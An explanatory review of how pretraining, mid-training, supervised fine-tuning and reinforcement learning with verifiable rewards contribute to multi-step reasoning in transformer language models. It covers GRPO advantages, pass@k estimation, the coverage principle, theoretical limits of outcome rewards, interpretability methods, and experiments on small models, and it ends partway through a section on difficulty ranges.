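# How pretraining and fine-tuning shape reasoning ability and internal structure in transformer language models

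## How language models are trained, and what counts as reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece across trillions of words. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network by training it to imitate worked solutions or by rewarding it for correct answers. After both stages, models can solve mathematics problems, write programs and carry out other tasks that take many steps that build on one another. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to this ability, and they are still working out which parts of the network produce it.

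Suppose a base model, one that has not yet been fine-tuned, solves a certain math problem in 2 of 100 attempts. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it solves the same problem in 90 of 100. The model may already have had the method and now use it more reliably, it may have learned to combine parts of the method it already had, or it may have learned a part it lacked. The improvement is consistent with all three explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

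### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models from a university laboratory in Abu Dhabi, gives dimensions that are fairly typical. The family's 7-billion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and turns each token of its input into a list of 4,096 numbers. That list passes through 36 layers. Each layer performs a computation on the list and adds the result back to it. The running list at each token position is called the residual stream.

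The model computes with two kinds of component. Attention heads, of which this model has 32 in every layer, move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward networks) then transform the combined information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

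Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each head and MLP layer does. The weights stay fixed while the network processes a text, and the temporary values it computes along the way are called activations. Whatever the model in the example learned from reinforcement learning is stored in its weights, and researchers can look for it there or in the activations those weights produce.

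### Reasoning inside one pass and reasoning written out

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) describes multi-step reasoning as drawing a conclusion through intermediate steps, each building on the one before. A transformer can do this in two places.

A model can reply "New Delhi" at once when asked for the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands. If it first identifies the country as India, that step happens in the activations, not in the text. Pan and colleagues call this implicit reasoning. They report evidence that early layers identify the linking item (here, India) and later layers use it. The network's depth limits how many such steps fit in one pass, since layer 5 cannot use a result computed in layer 30.

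In explicit reasoning, the model writes out its intermediate steps as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a result from a late layer can be fed back into the first layer. To write a 500-token solution, the 7-billion-parameter model makes 500 passes through its 36 layers. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought helped a good deal in mathematics and symbolic logic, but little or not at all in most other areas.

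A correct answer is weak evidence for either kind of reasoning. "Taj Mahal" and "New Delhi" occur together in a great deal of text, so a model could link them directly without representing India. A written chain of reasoning also may not record the computation that produced the answer. Most studies therefore use accuracy on problems that need several steps as a working criterion. Only studies of network internals check whether the network represents the intermediate results.

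The distinction matters for the opening example because reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a whole written solution, while the weights it changes are used in every pass. The improved model might compute something new in each pass, or it might compute much the same things as before and combine them in a better order.

### The training stages and their signals

Pretraining scores the model only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Training adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Nobody marks reasoning as right or wrong at this stage, so reasoning lowers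 the loss only where it helps the model predict the next token, as it does at the last line of a worked sum.

The result is a model that continues text. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, stresses that a base model does not yet answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions in the same style.

Recent base models are trained on more than ordinary web pages. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, and the corpus includes terabytes of mathematics solutions and reasoning about code, along with a smaller set written in the style of fine-tuning data. When such a model solves a hard problem twice in a hundred tries, it may be drawing on worked solutions that its developers included to help it solve such problems. What a base model can do before fine-tuning therefore depends partly on its developers'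 choice of data.

Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but narrows the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically one that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion more tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, coding and records of models using tools. The base model is the model at the end of mid-training, or at the end of pretraining if there is no mid-training.

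Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on problems paired with good answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining but usually computes it only on the answer tokens, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does. Every token of the reference answer is a target, so SFT can push a model towards a solution that it would almost never have written itself. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. The weakness of SFT is that it treats one wording as correct and gives no credit for a different route to the same result.

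Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no solutions. The model makes its own attempts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The signal for a solution of several thousand tokens is often a single number, 1 or 0. (A further method, preference tuning, trains on judgements of which of two answers people prefer. It matters less for multi-step reasoning.)

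The order of these steps varies. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the recipes from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning from human judgements, to DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025), which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and finished with SFT. A comparison "before and after fine-tuning" can therefore mean quite different things from one model to the next.

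The share of computing power used for fine-tuning has also grown. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the combined computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. It is less clear how much this added computing power contributes to the models' abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus and that the various other methods are mostly "harnessing" it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss that Pachocki published with this argument, but with nearly the opposite emphasis. Because the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity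 As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The two readings are compatible, because harnessing could be very valuable even though pretraining loss cannot measure its effect. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning.

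### How a model learns from its own attempts

The RLVR algorithm that recurs most often in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt receives a reward r. The algorithm then compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards, and A is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Earlier methods used a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the reward to expect from an attempt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the computation the second network required.

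Take 16 attempts, the number that K2-Horizon's developers used for their scientific-reasoning specialist and that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports for another large model. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. Other outcomes give other weights:

| Successes in 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
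|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same holds if all 16 succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance of such a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate per attempt and G is the number of attempts. For the problem in the opening example, with a 2% success rate and 16 attempts, that chance is about 72% at the start of training, and most of the remaining groups would contain exactly one success. With 64 attempts, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it falls to about 27%. But at a success rate of one in ten thousand, even 64 attempts all fail more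 than 99% of the time. Learning therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the model gives to correct full solutions before fine-tuning starts. A problem that is too hard at first can still become learnable later if training on easier problems raises its success rate.

Bay and Yearick also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from one problem is the standard deviation in the last column multiplied by the difference between the average successful and the average failed attempt. The model therefore learns most from evenly split groups. Whether the algorithm should divide by the standard deviation at all is unsettled. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing biases training towards problems on which the attempts mostly agree, while not dividing gives less weight to problems with only a few correct answers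 among many failures. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one success in 16 has about half the weight of an evenly split group when the algorithm divides, and about a quarter when it does not. The choice therefore matters in studies of whether reinforcement learning can build on rare successes.

Every token in the successful attempt also gets the same advantage of +3.87, including tokens in detours and in mistakes that happened to cancel out. Useful steps stand out only over many groups, because they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

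### Counting successes over many attempts

A single success rate does not show the difference between a model that never solves a problem and one that rarely does. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts, pass@16 is about 28%, pass@64 about 73% and pass@128 about 92%. The fine-tuned model from the example succeeds on 90% of attempts, so its pass@2 is 99%. The gap between the two models is 88 percentage points at k = 1 and under 8 at k = 128.

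In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed rate into that formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator now in general use. Draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, three of which miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. The simpler formula would have given 0.44.

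Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. It solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample and 70.2% when any of 100 samples could count. The higher figure assumes a way to identify a correct answer, and for Codex they used each problem's own tests. A further-trained version solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests to select from its 100 samples, but 44.5% when they used the model's own confidence. A high pass@k shows that the model's samples often include a correct answer, which is much less useful to someone who has no way of checking them.

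Average pass@k over a benchmark does not behave like pass@k on a single problem. If a model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others, its pass@128 is still 2%. Pass@k also depends on temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For one Codex model the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, so a comparison at a fixed temperature can favour one model over another. Researchers disagree about how far pass@k at large k reveals the limits of a base model.

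### Tools for looking inside the network

Success rates describe behaviour. To find out what a network computes, researchers record its activations or interfere with them.

Probing is the least invasive method. A researcher records activations at some layer for many inputs and trains a simple classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether the model's upcoming answer will be correct. If the classifier works, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

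Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular component. The researcher removes the component's output, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the model needs the component. A small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other components sometimes compensate.

In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal is, and a second asks the same about the Eiffel Tower. If copying the activations at one position and layer from the second run into the first changes the answer from New Delhi to Paris, those activations carried the information that decided the answer. A variant copies values from a later layer back into an earlier one. Pan and colleagues describe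 work in which this repaired some failed two-step answers, apparently because the model had computed the linking item (the country, in this example) too late to use it.

A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations. To compute one, researchers commonly average the activations on text where the model goes back to correct itself and subtract the average on text where it does not. They then add the difference to the residual stream during a new run. If the model starts to correct itself, the direction can induce the behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such studies. One of them reports that directions for backtracking already exist in base models, which is directly relevant to what fine-tuning adds.

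Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without first choosing a behaviour to study. These small networks learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given direction, or feature, and give it a label such as "expresses uncertainty". The approximation loses some information, and the labels are human interpretations that need testing with the other methods.

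### Three candidate answers

Amplification is the view that fine-tuning raises the frequency of correct solutions that the base model already produces. In the opening example, this implies that the 90 correct solutions look much like the original 2, and that the base model would catch up given enough attempts. A researcher would expect to find the same computations inside the network before and after fine-tuning, differing mainly in when the model uses them.

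According to the composition view, the base model already has the primitive skills, which are the single operations that make up longer solutions, and fine-tuning combines them into procedures that the model did not produce in practice before. If so, the base model should pass tests of each skill separately but fail tests that combine them, even over many attempts.

The third possibility is acquisition, in which fine-tuning adds a primitive skill that the base model lacked. In that case, the base model should fail a test of that skill alone and the fine-tuned model should pass it. SFT could add the skill directly because its training solutions come from outside the model. RLVR could reinforce the skill only after it appeared by chance in the model's own attempts.

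Hu and colleagues cite research in support of each, and the answers can be true of different skills in the same model. The difference between amplification and composition is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost every text some probability, however small. Suppose a solution takes five independent steps and the base model gets each one right 46% of the time. It then solves the problem in 2% of attempts, and raising its accuracy on each step to 98% would raise that to 90%. On a problem with twenty such steps, the base model would succeed about once in five and a half million attempts, and the improved model two times in three. An experimenter would probably report amplification after seeing only the five-step problem but a new ability after seeing only the twenty-step one, although the change in each step was the same.

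## What theory says pretraining must supply

### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The standard proof replaces each layer with a small circuit that does the same computation, then joins these circuits together. Since the number of layers does not grow with the input, neither does the depth of the combined circuit. With realistic numerical precision, any problem a transformer can decide in one pass therefore belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates.

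Written steps relax the limit by an amount that depends on their number. With about log n steps on an input of n tokens, the transformer still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, a transformer with a slightly idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time as it moves along a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the position, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there. Complexity theorists believe that polynomial time is much larger than TC⁰, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open.

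Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of swaps, if its number of chain-of-thought steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. They also warn that such results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

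Fine-tuning normally adds no layers, so it cannot raise the limit on what a model can compute in a single forward pass. A fine-tuned model can get around this limit by writing more intermediate steps or more useful ones. Its base model has the same architecture and could in principle write the same steps, but whether it does depends on what it learned in training.

### Chaining facts that appear in different places

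Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that written steps help because any one text covers only closely related facts. An encyclopedia page on France names its capital and a page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages describe the climate of France's capital in those terms. A model that answers the question directly has to estimate a relationship it has rarely seen. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two relationships it has seen often. In symbols, when A affects C only through B,

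P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for a chain of variables and training data that shows only adjacent pairs, the estimate on the right has less bias than a direct estimate of the left side.

They then trained small transformers from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another. Each training sample listed a cluster of neighbouring variables and never included both members of certain chosen pairs. When the researchers asked about those pairs, the models were much more accurate if they first generated values for other variables. They did about as well when they chose these intermediate variables themselves as when they were given ideal ones. The benefit largely disappeared when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other or listed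 nearly all the variables at once. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training data to match the accuracy achieved with intermediate variables, even though its samples included the chosen pairs.

In these experiments, next-token prediction without any fine-tuning produced models that could link facts they had never seen together, although the data was far simpler than natural language.

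### The coverage principle

A base model may be able to write a correct chain of steps and still do so too rarely for reinforcement learning to find it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse when next-token prediction makes good answers frequent enough. They define the coverage profile of a trained model q, relative to the distribution p that produced its training data, as

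Cov_N = Pr[ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a full response drawn from the data distribution p, and N is the number of attempts allowed at each prompt. The profile is the share of responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under p, so a lower profile means better coverage. If a solution has probability 0.1 in the data and 0.001 in the model, it is 100 times less likely under the model, and it counts as missed when N is 64 but not when N is 128.

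Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and a checker picks the best. Some form of coverage also seems necessary for reinforcement learning, but nobody has established the minimal condition. The best-of-N guarantee holds only if the training data contain good solutions. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct and the model misses a share δ of all responses at N/10, the error at N is guaranteed to be at most about 10δ.

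Next-token prediction improves coverage because of the logarithm in its loss. A response whose probability is 100 times too low adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the loss. A model that did this to many responses would fit the training data visibly worse than its competitors, so training would not select it. The resulting bound has the form

Cov_N ≲ F / log N + G

where F and G depend on how varied the possible models are and shrink as the number of training examples grows. In the general bound, neither contains the length of the response explicitly. The division by log N means that coverage improves faster at larger budgets, at least while F is the larger term.

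### Why the loss can mislead

Suppose a response comes up once in 1,000 draws. A training set of 500 examples has about a 61% chance of not including it. If it doesn't, the model that best fits those examples gives the response zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite even though it misses only 0.1% of responses. The loss is an average that a few very bad misses can dominate, while the coverage profile counts each miss once.

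Long responses cause a similar problem. KL divergence, the part of the loss that a perfect model would remove, adds up token by token over a response. By a general inequality, about exp(KL/ε) attempts are enough to keep the failure rate at ε. If the avoidable loss is 0.002 per token, the KL divergence over 1,000 tokens is 2. The bound for a 10% failure rate is then e²⁰ attempts, or nearly 500 million, and doubling the length squares that number.

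Real training does much better than this calculation suggests. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that KL divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile did not change with length. KL divergence also kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling. They propose choosing a checkpoint by tournament instead. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every rival, counts how often it gives a held-out response a probability at least N times lower than the rival does, and keeps the checkpoint whose worst count is smallest. Researchers have measured a link across models between pretraining loss and later gains, but two checkpoints with equal loss can be quite different starting points for reinforcement learning.

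### Ten steps that each work half the time

Coverage of long solutions depends heavily on how reliable each step is. For example, a problem might have ten independent steps that must all be right, and the model might attempt it in groups of 16, as in GRPO.

| Success rate per step | Success rate of a whole attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Average attempts until a success |
|---|---|---|---|
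| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,024 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 19% | 74 |
| 80% | 11% | 84% | 9 |

A model that gets each step right half the time has some of every skill involved, but about 98% of its groups contain only failures, so it learns nothing from them. At 80% per step, most groups contain a success. Extra pretraining or mid-training that raised the per-step rate from 50% to 80% would make useful groups more than 50 times as common, even if the model never saw a solution to the full problem. Someone who compared only the final models might then credit reinforcement learning with the entire gain.

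### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how the cost of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, which make rewarded attempts more likely. In their setting each prompt has one correct answer of H tokens, with V possible choices for each token, and the reward is 1 only if the entire answer is right. (The paper uses N for the length and k for the number of choices.) If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, then raising that probability to 1 − ε takes on the order of

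(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. A reward query is one check of one attempt, and ε is the error that remains after training. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features distinguish the right next token from the others. With all feature vectors scaled to length at most 1, some weight vector of length 1 must score the right token at least γ above every alternative, given that the earlier tokens are correct.

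The formula follows from how the method searches. The current model answers first. If it fails, the method draws more attempts from a mixture of the base model and random tokens until one succeeds, which takes on the order of 1/α tries, and then learns from the success. About 1/γ² such corrections are enough, and the remaining term covers the prompts needed to bring the error down to ε. With ε and γ both at 0.1, an α of 2% gives 6,000 queries and an α of 1 in 1,024 gives about 103,000. The theorem leaves out constants, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the second problem needs about 17 times as many queries as the first.

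If the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random, α is 1/V^H, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer. To bring the average error over all prompts down to ε, training has to succeed on all but a share ε of them. The number of queries therefore depends on α for the hardest prompts that training must get right, a value that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses the same base model and rewards only final answers can do substantially better. A better pretraining algorithm can't help much in the worst case either, because the likelihood quantile stays at the level of random guessing until there are enough training examples for pretraining alone to reach an error of about ε.

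A small artificial model illustrates this. Its answers had 128 tokens, each with 32 choices, so the number of possible answers, V^H, is more than 10¹⁹². Four of the 32 prompt clusters had centres with a starting α below one in a trillion. After 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, all four were still at essentially zero, while prompts with a larger α improved.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with its base model on 500 competition mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raised the success rate across most of the difficulty range, but both models solved none of the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence because they drew only 64 attempts per problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 64 about 94% of the time, so failing every attempt does not show that the base model cannot solve a problem.

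### Rewarding each step

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps, which in theory removes the exponential dependence on H. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a checker that reports after every token whether the answer is correct so far. The method can then try tokens at one position until it finds the right one, then move to the next. Even random guessing finds each token in about V tries, so the worst-case number of queries falls from about (V^H + 1/ε)/γ² to about (H·V + 1/ε)/γ². In their artificial example, H·V is 4,096. With process rewards, the probability of a correct answer also rose on the four clusters where outcome rewards had produced no improvement.

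In the ten-step problem, a model with a 50% success rate per step needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total, if each step is checked. Without the checks, it needs an average of 1,024 full attempts.

With outcome rewards, pretraining must supply a model that sometimes produces the full solution. With process rewards, the model only has to sometimes take the right next step after a correct beginning, which is close to what the composition view assumes base models can do. However, this requires a perfect checker of partial work, which is a strong assumption because such a checker already contains most of the solution. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn one efficiently.

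### What the proofs leave out

The barrier theorems describe linear models with fixed features. In these models, a fixed function turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector, and training changes only the weights that convert this vector into next-token probabilities. Fine-tuning a real transformer can change every layer, including the features. Training on easy problems might then make a hard problem's solution much more likely, in ways that fixed features would not allow. The lower bounds also concern the worst case. They show that some collection of problems is exponentially hard, but mathematics or programming problems may not resemble it. Small transformers trained on a grammar of rewrite rules seem to have crossed the barrier.

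Other simplifications also matter. The main analysis starts training from zero weights and uses the base model only to generate attempts, whereas actual fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Each prompt has exactly one acceptable answer, token for token, while a real problem usually has many valid solutions. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that coverage of final answers can therefore be better than coverage of particular solutions.

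Their main theorem applies to much more than linear models, but it assumes that training finds the best-fitting model, that some available model matches the data exactly, and that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining and fine-tuning. To analyse ordinary gradient descent in a single pass over the data, they had to return to linear models with fixed features. The bound then depended on response length again, and they removed this dependence by limiting the size of each update.

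### When good solutions are rare but present

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show what reinforcement learning can achieve when coverage is adequate. In their main task, a model must say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples give the running result after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer.

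After pretraining on about ten million examples, a small transformer that always chose its most likely next token answered immediately and was right half the time, no better than chance. After very little further training using GRPO with a reward for the final answer, its accuracy rose to 100% and its typical response grew from one token to 50.

The base model could already solve the task by writing out the running results. When the researchers sampled from it instead of taking the most likely token, it did this about 25% of the time and guessed otherwise. Rewarding correct answers favours these long responses, because all of them are correct and only half of the guesses are. If training keeps only the correct responses, the odds of a long response double with each round. Once long responses make up more than a third of the total, the most likely continuation after the first token is to keep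 going rather than stop. A model that starts at 25% passes that threshold after one round, and one that starts at 1% passes it after six. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, showing that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning takes a manageable number of steps as long as the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small in the number of bits.

This is amplification, although a test of the model's most likely answer would have shown a jump from chance to perfect accuracy. It also adds to the circuit results by showing that written steps can make a task easier to learn, as well as possible to compute. Even a shallow transformer can represent this task in a single pass, but pretraining failed to find the weights for doing so within any reasonable amount of data.

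Multiplication gave similar results. On five-digit numbers, accuracy rose from near zero to 100% for models that had begun to learn from the long examples. In the hardest version, with seven-digit numbers and written working in 10% of the examples, models did not learn the long method during pretraining in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning then failed too. The team also trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems with written working in only 5% of the solutions. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched and then surpassed a model trained on full solutions. Its later answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, which the researchers attribute to material from the original pretraining.

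### Changing coverage directly

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the coverage principle experimentally in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They measured how often several models produced a chosen film quotation, then rewarded the models only for reproducing it in full. They also prepared versions of each model by training them to produce the quotation more often, or never.

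| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After | More exposure: before | More exposure: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

All the models with suppressed quotations stayed at zero. Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four, but its size did not help until the researchers had made the quotation likely enough to appear. Rewarding partial similarity to the quotation raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward.

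Clay and colleagues repeated the test on a single problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with an outcome reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for five intermediate results. Some of the later solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution, which fits the composition view.

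They conclude that the limit lies in sparse rewards, not in reinforcement learning itself. The result agrees with the theory of process rewards, but it comes from one problem used for both training and testing, with a reward built from that problem's known solution. The starting model had also already been fine-tuned. Low coverage does not fully explain the outcome reward's poor results, since Qwen2-7B learned the quotation from a starting rate of 3.5%. At 3.9%, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success almost half the time.

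When the researchers gave partial credit to the version of the model they had trained away from the correct answer, its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it recovered intermediate results. It still never solved the problem in 128 test attempts.

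## Experiments on small models trained from scratch

Clay and colleagues could make a film quotation more or less likely before reinforcement learning, but they could not find out what else was in their models' pretraining data. Much of this research uses Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba has not published the synthetic mathematics and code used to pretrain them. If such a model learns to solve a new kind of problem during reinforcement learning, outsiders cannot check whether its pretraining data included thousands of worked examples or none.

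Some researchers pretrain small models themselves. They write or choose all the training text, so they know which operations appear in it and how often. In the most artificial setups, a program can also check every step of every solution. Researchers can then change one feature of the pretraining data, repeat the training and see what difference it makes.

### Choosing among learned formats

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and up to three public sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language, so the format of each answer showed which set the model was imitating. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, mostly with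 PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

Within one pass over the training problems, almost all of the smaller model's answers were TinyGSM-style code. Its pass@1 rose fastest during the same period, while its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. The amplification view predicts this pattern. A stronger KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, preserved some ordinary-language answers and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

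Fine-tuning usually settled on the format that had been most accurate beforehand, even if it was not the most common. In one run, 62% of the base model's answers followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% followed TinyGSM, yet fine-tuning settled on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model's mix of formats was similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but fine-tuning settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and the final accuracy was lower. Model size also affected the outcome. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on all three sets, moved to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

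Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy within a single format, as it did for a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM. The larger models improved on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that they did not train on. The model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, and a model with TinyGSM as its only set of worked problems rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. *Select and Improve* (2026), a later study of mathematical reasoning, likewise attributes the largest gains to selecting among strategies learned in pretraining, and reports no new reasoning patterns.

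However, *Echo Chamber* was poorly suited to finding new patterns. All three datasets drew partly on GSM8K's training questions, so pretraining had covered this kind of problem thoroughly. The format labels are also too coarse to reveal a new combination of steps inside a TinyGSM-style program. A better test needs problems beyond the range of pretraining and a way to check the steps.

### Problems longer than any in pretraining

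In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built such a test from arithmetic problems. Their program generates a network of quantities, some calculated from others, and turns it into a story about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival. In a short problem, a city might have 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, and the task is to find the total. The researchers measure a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it.

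One experiment used a model with 100 million parameters, pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The solutions define one quantity at a time, so a program could compare each step with the correct one. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. After pretraining, the model solved close to 100% of problems with 2 to 10 operations at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20.

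Starting from this base model, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty, with about 200,000 problems each:

| Operations in the training problems | Position relative to pretraining | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | inside the range | flat |
| 9–12 | across its upper limit | rose |
| 11–14 | just beyond it | rose |
| 17–20 | far beyond it | flat |

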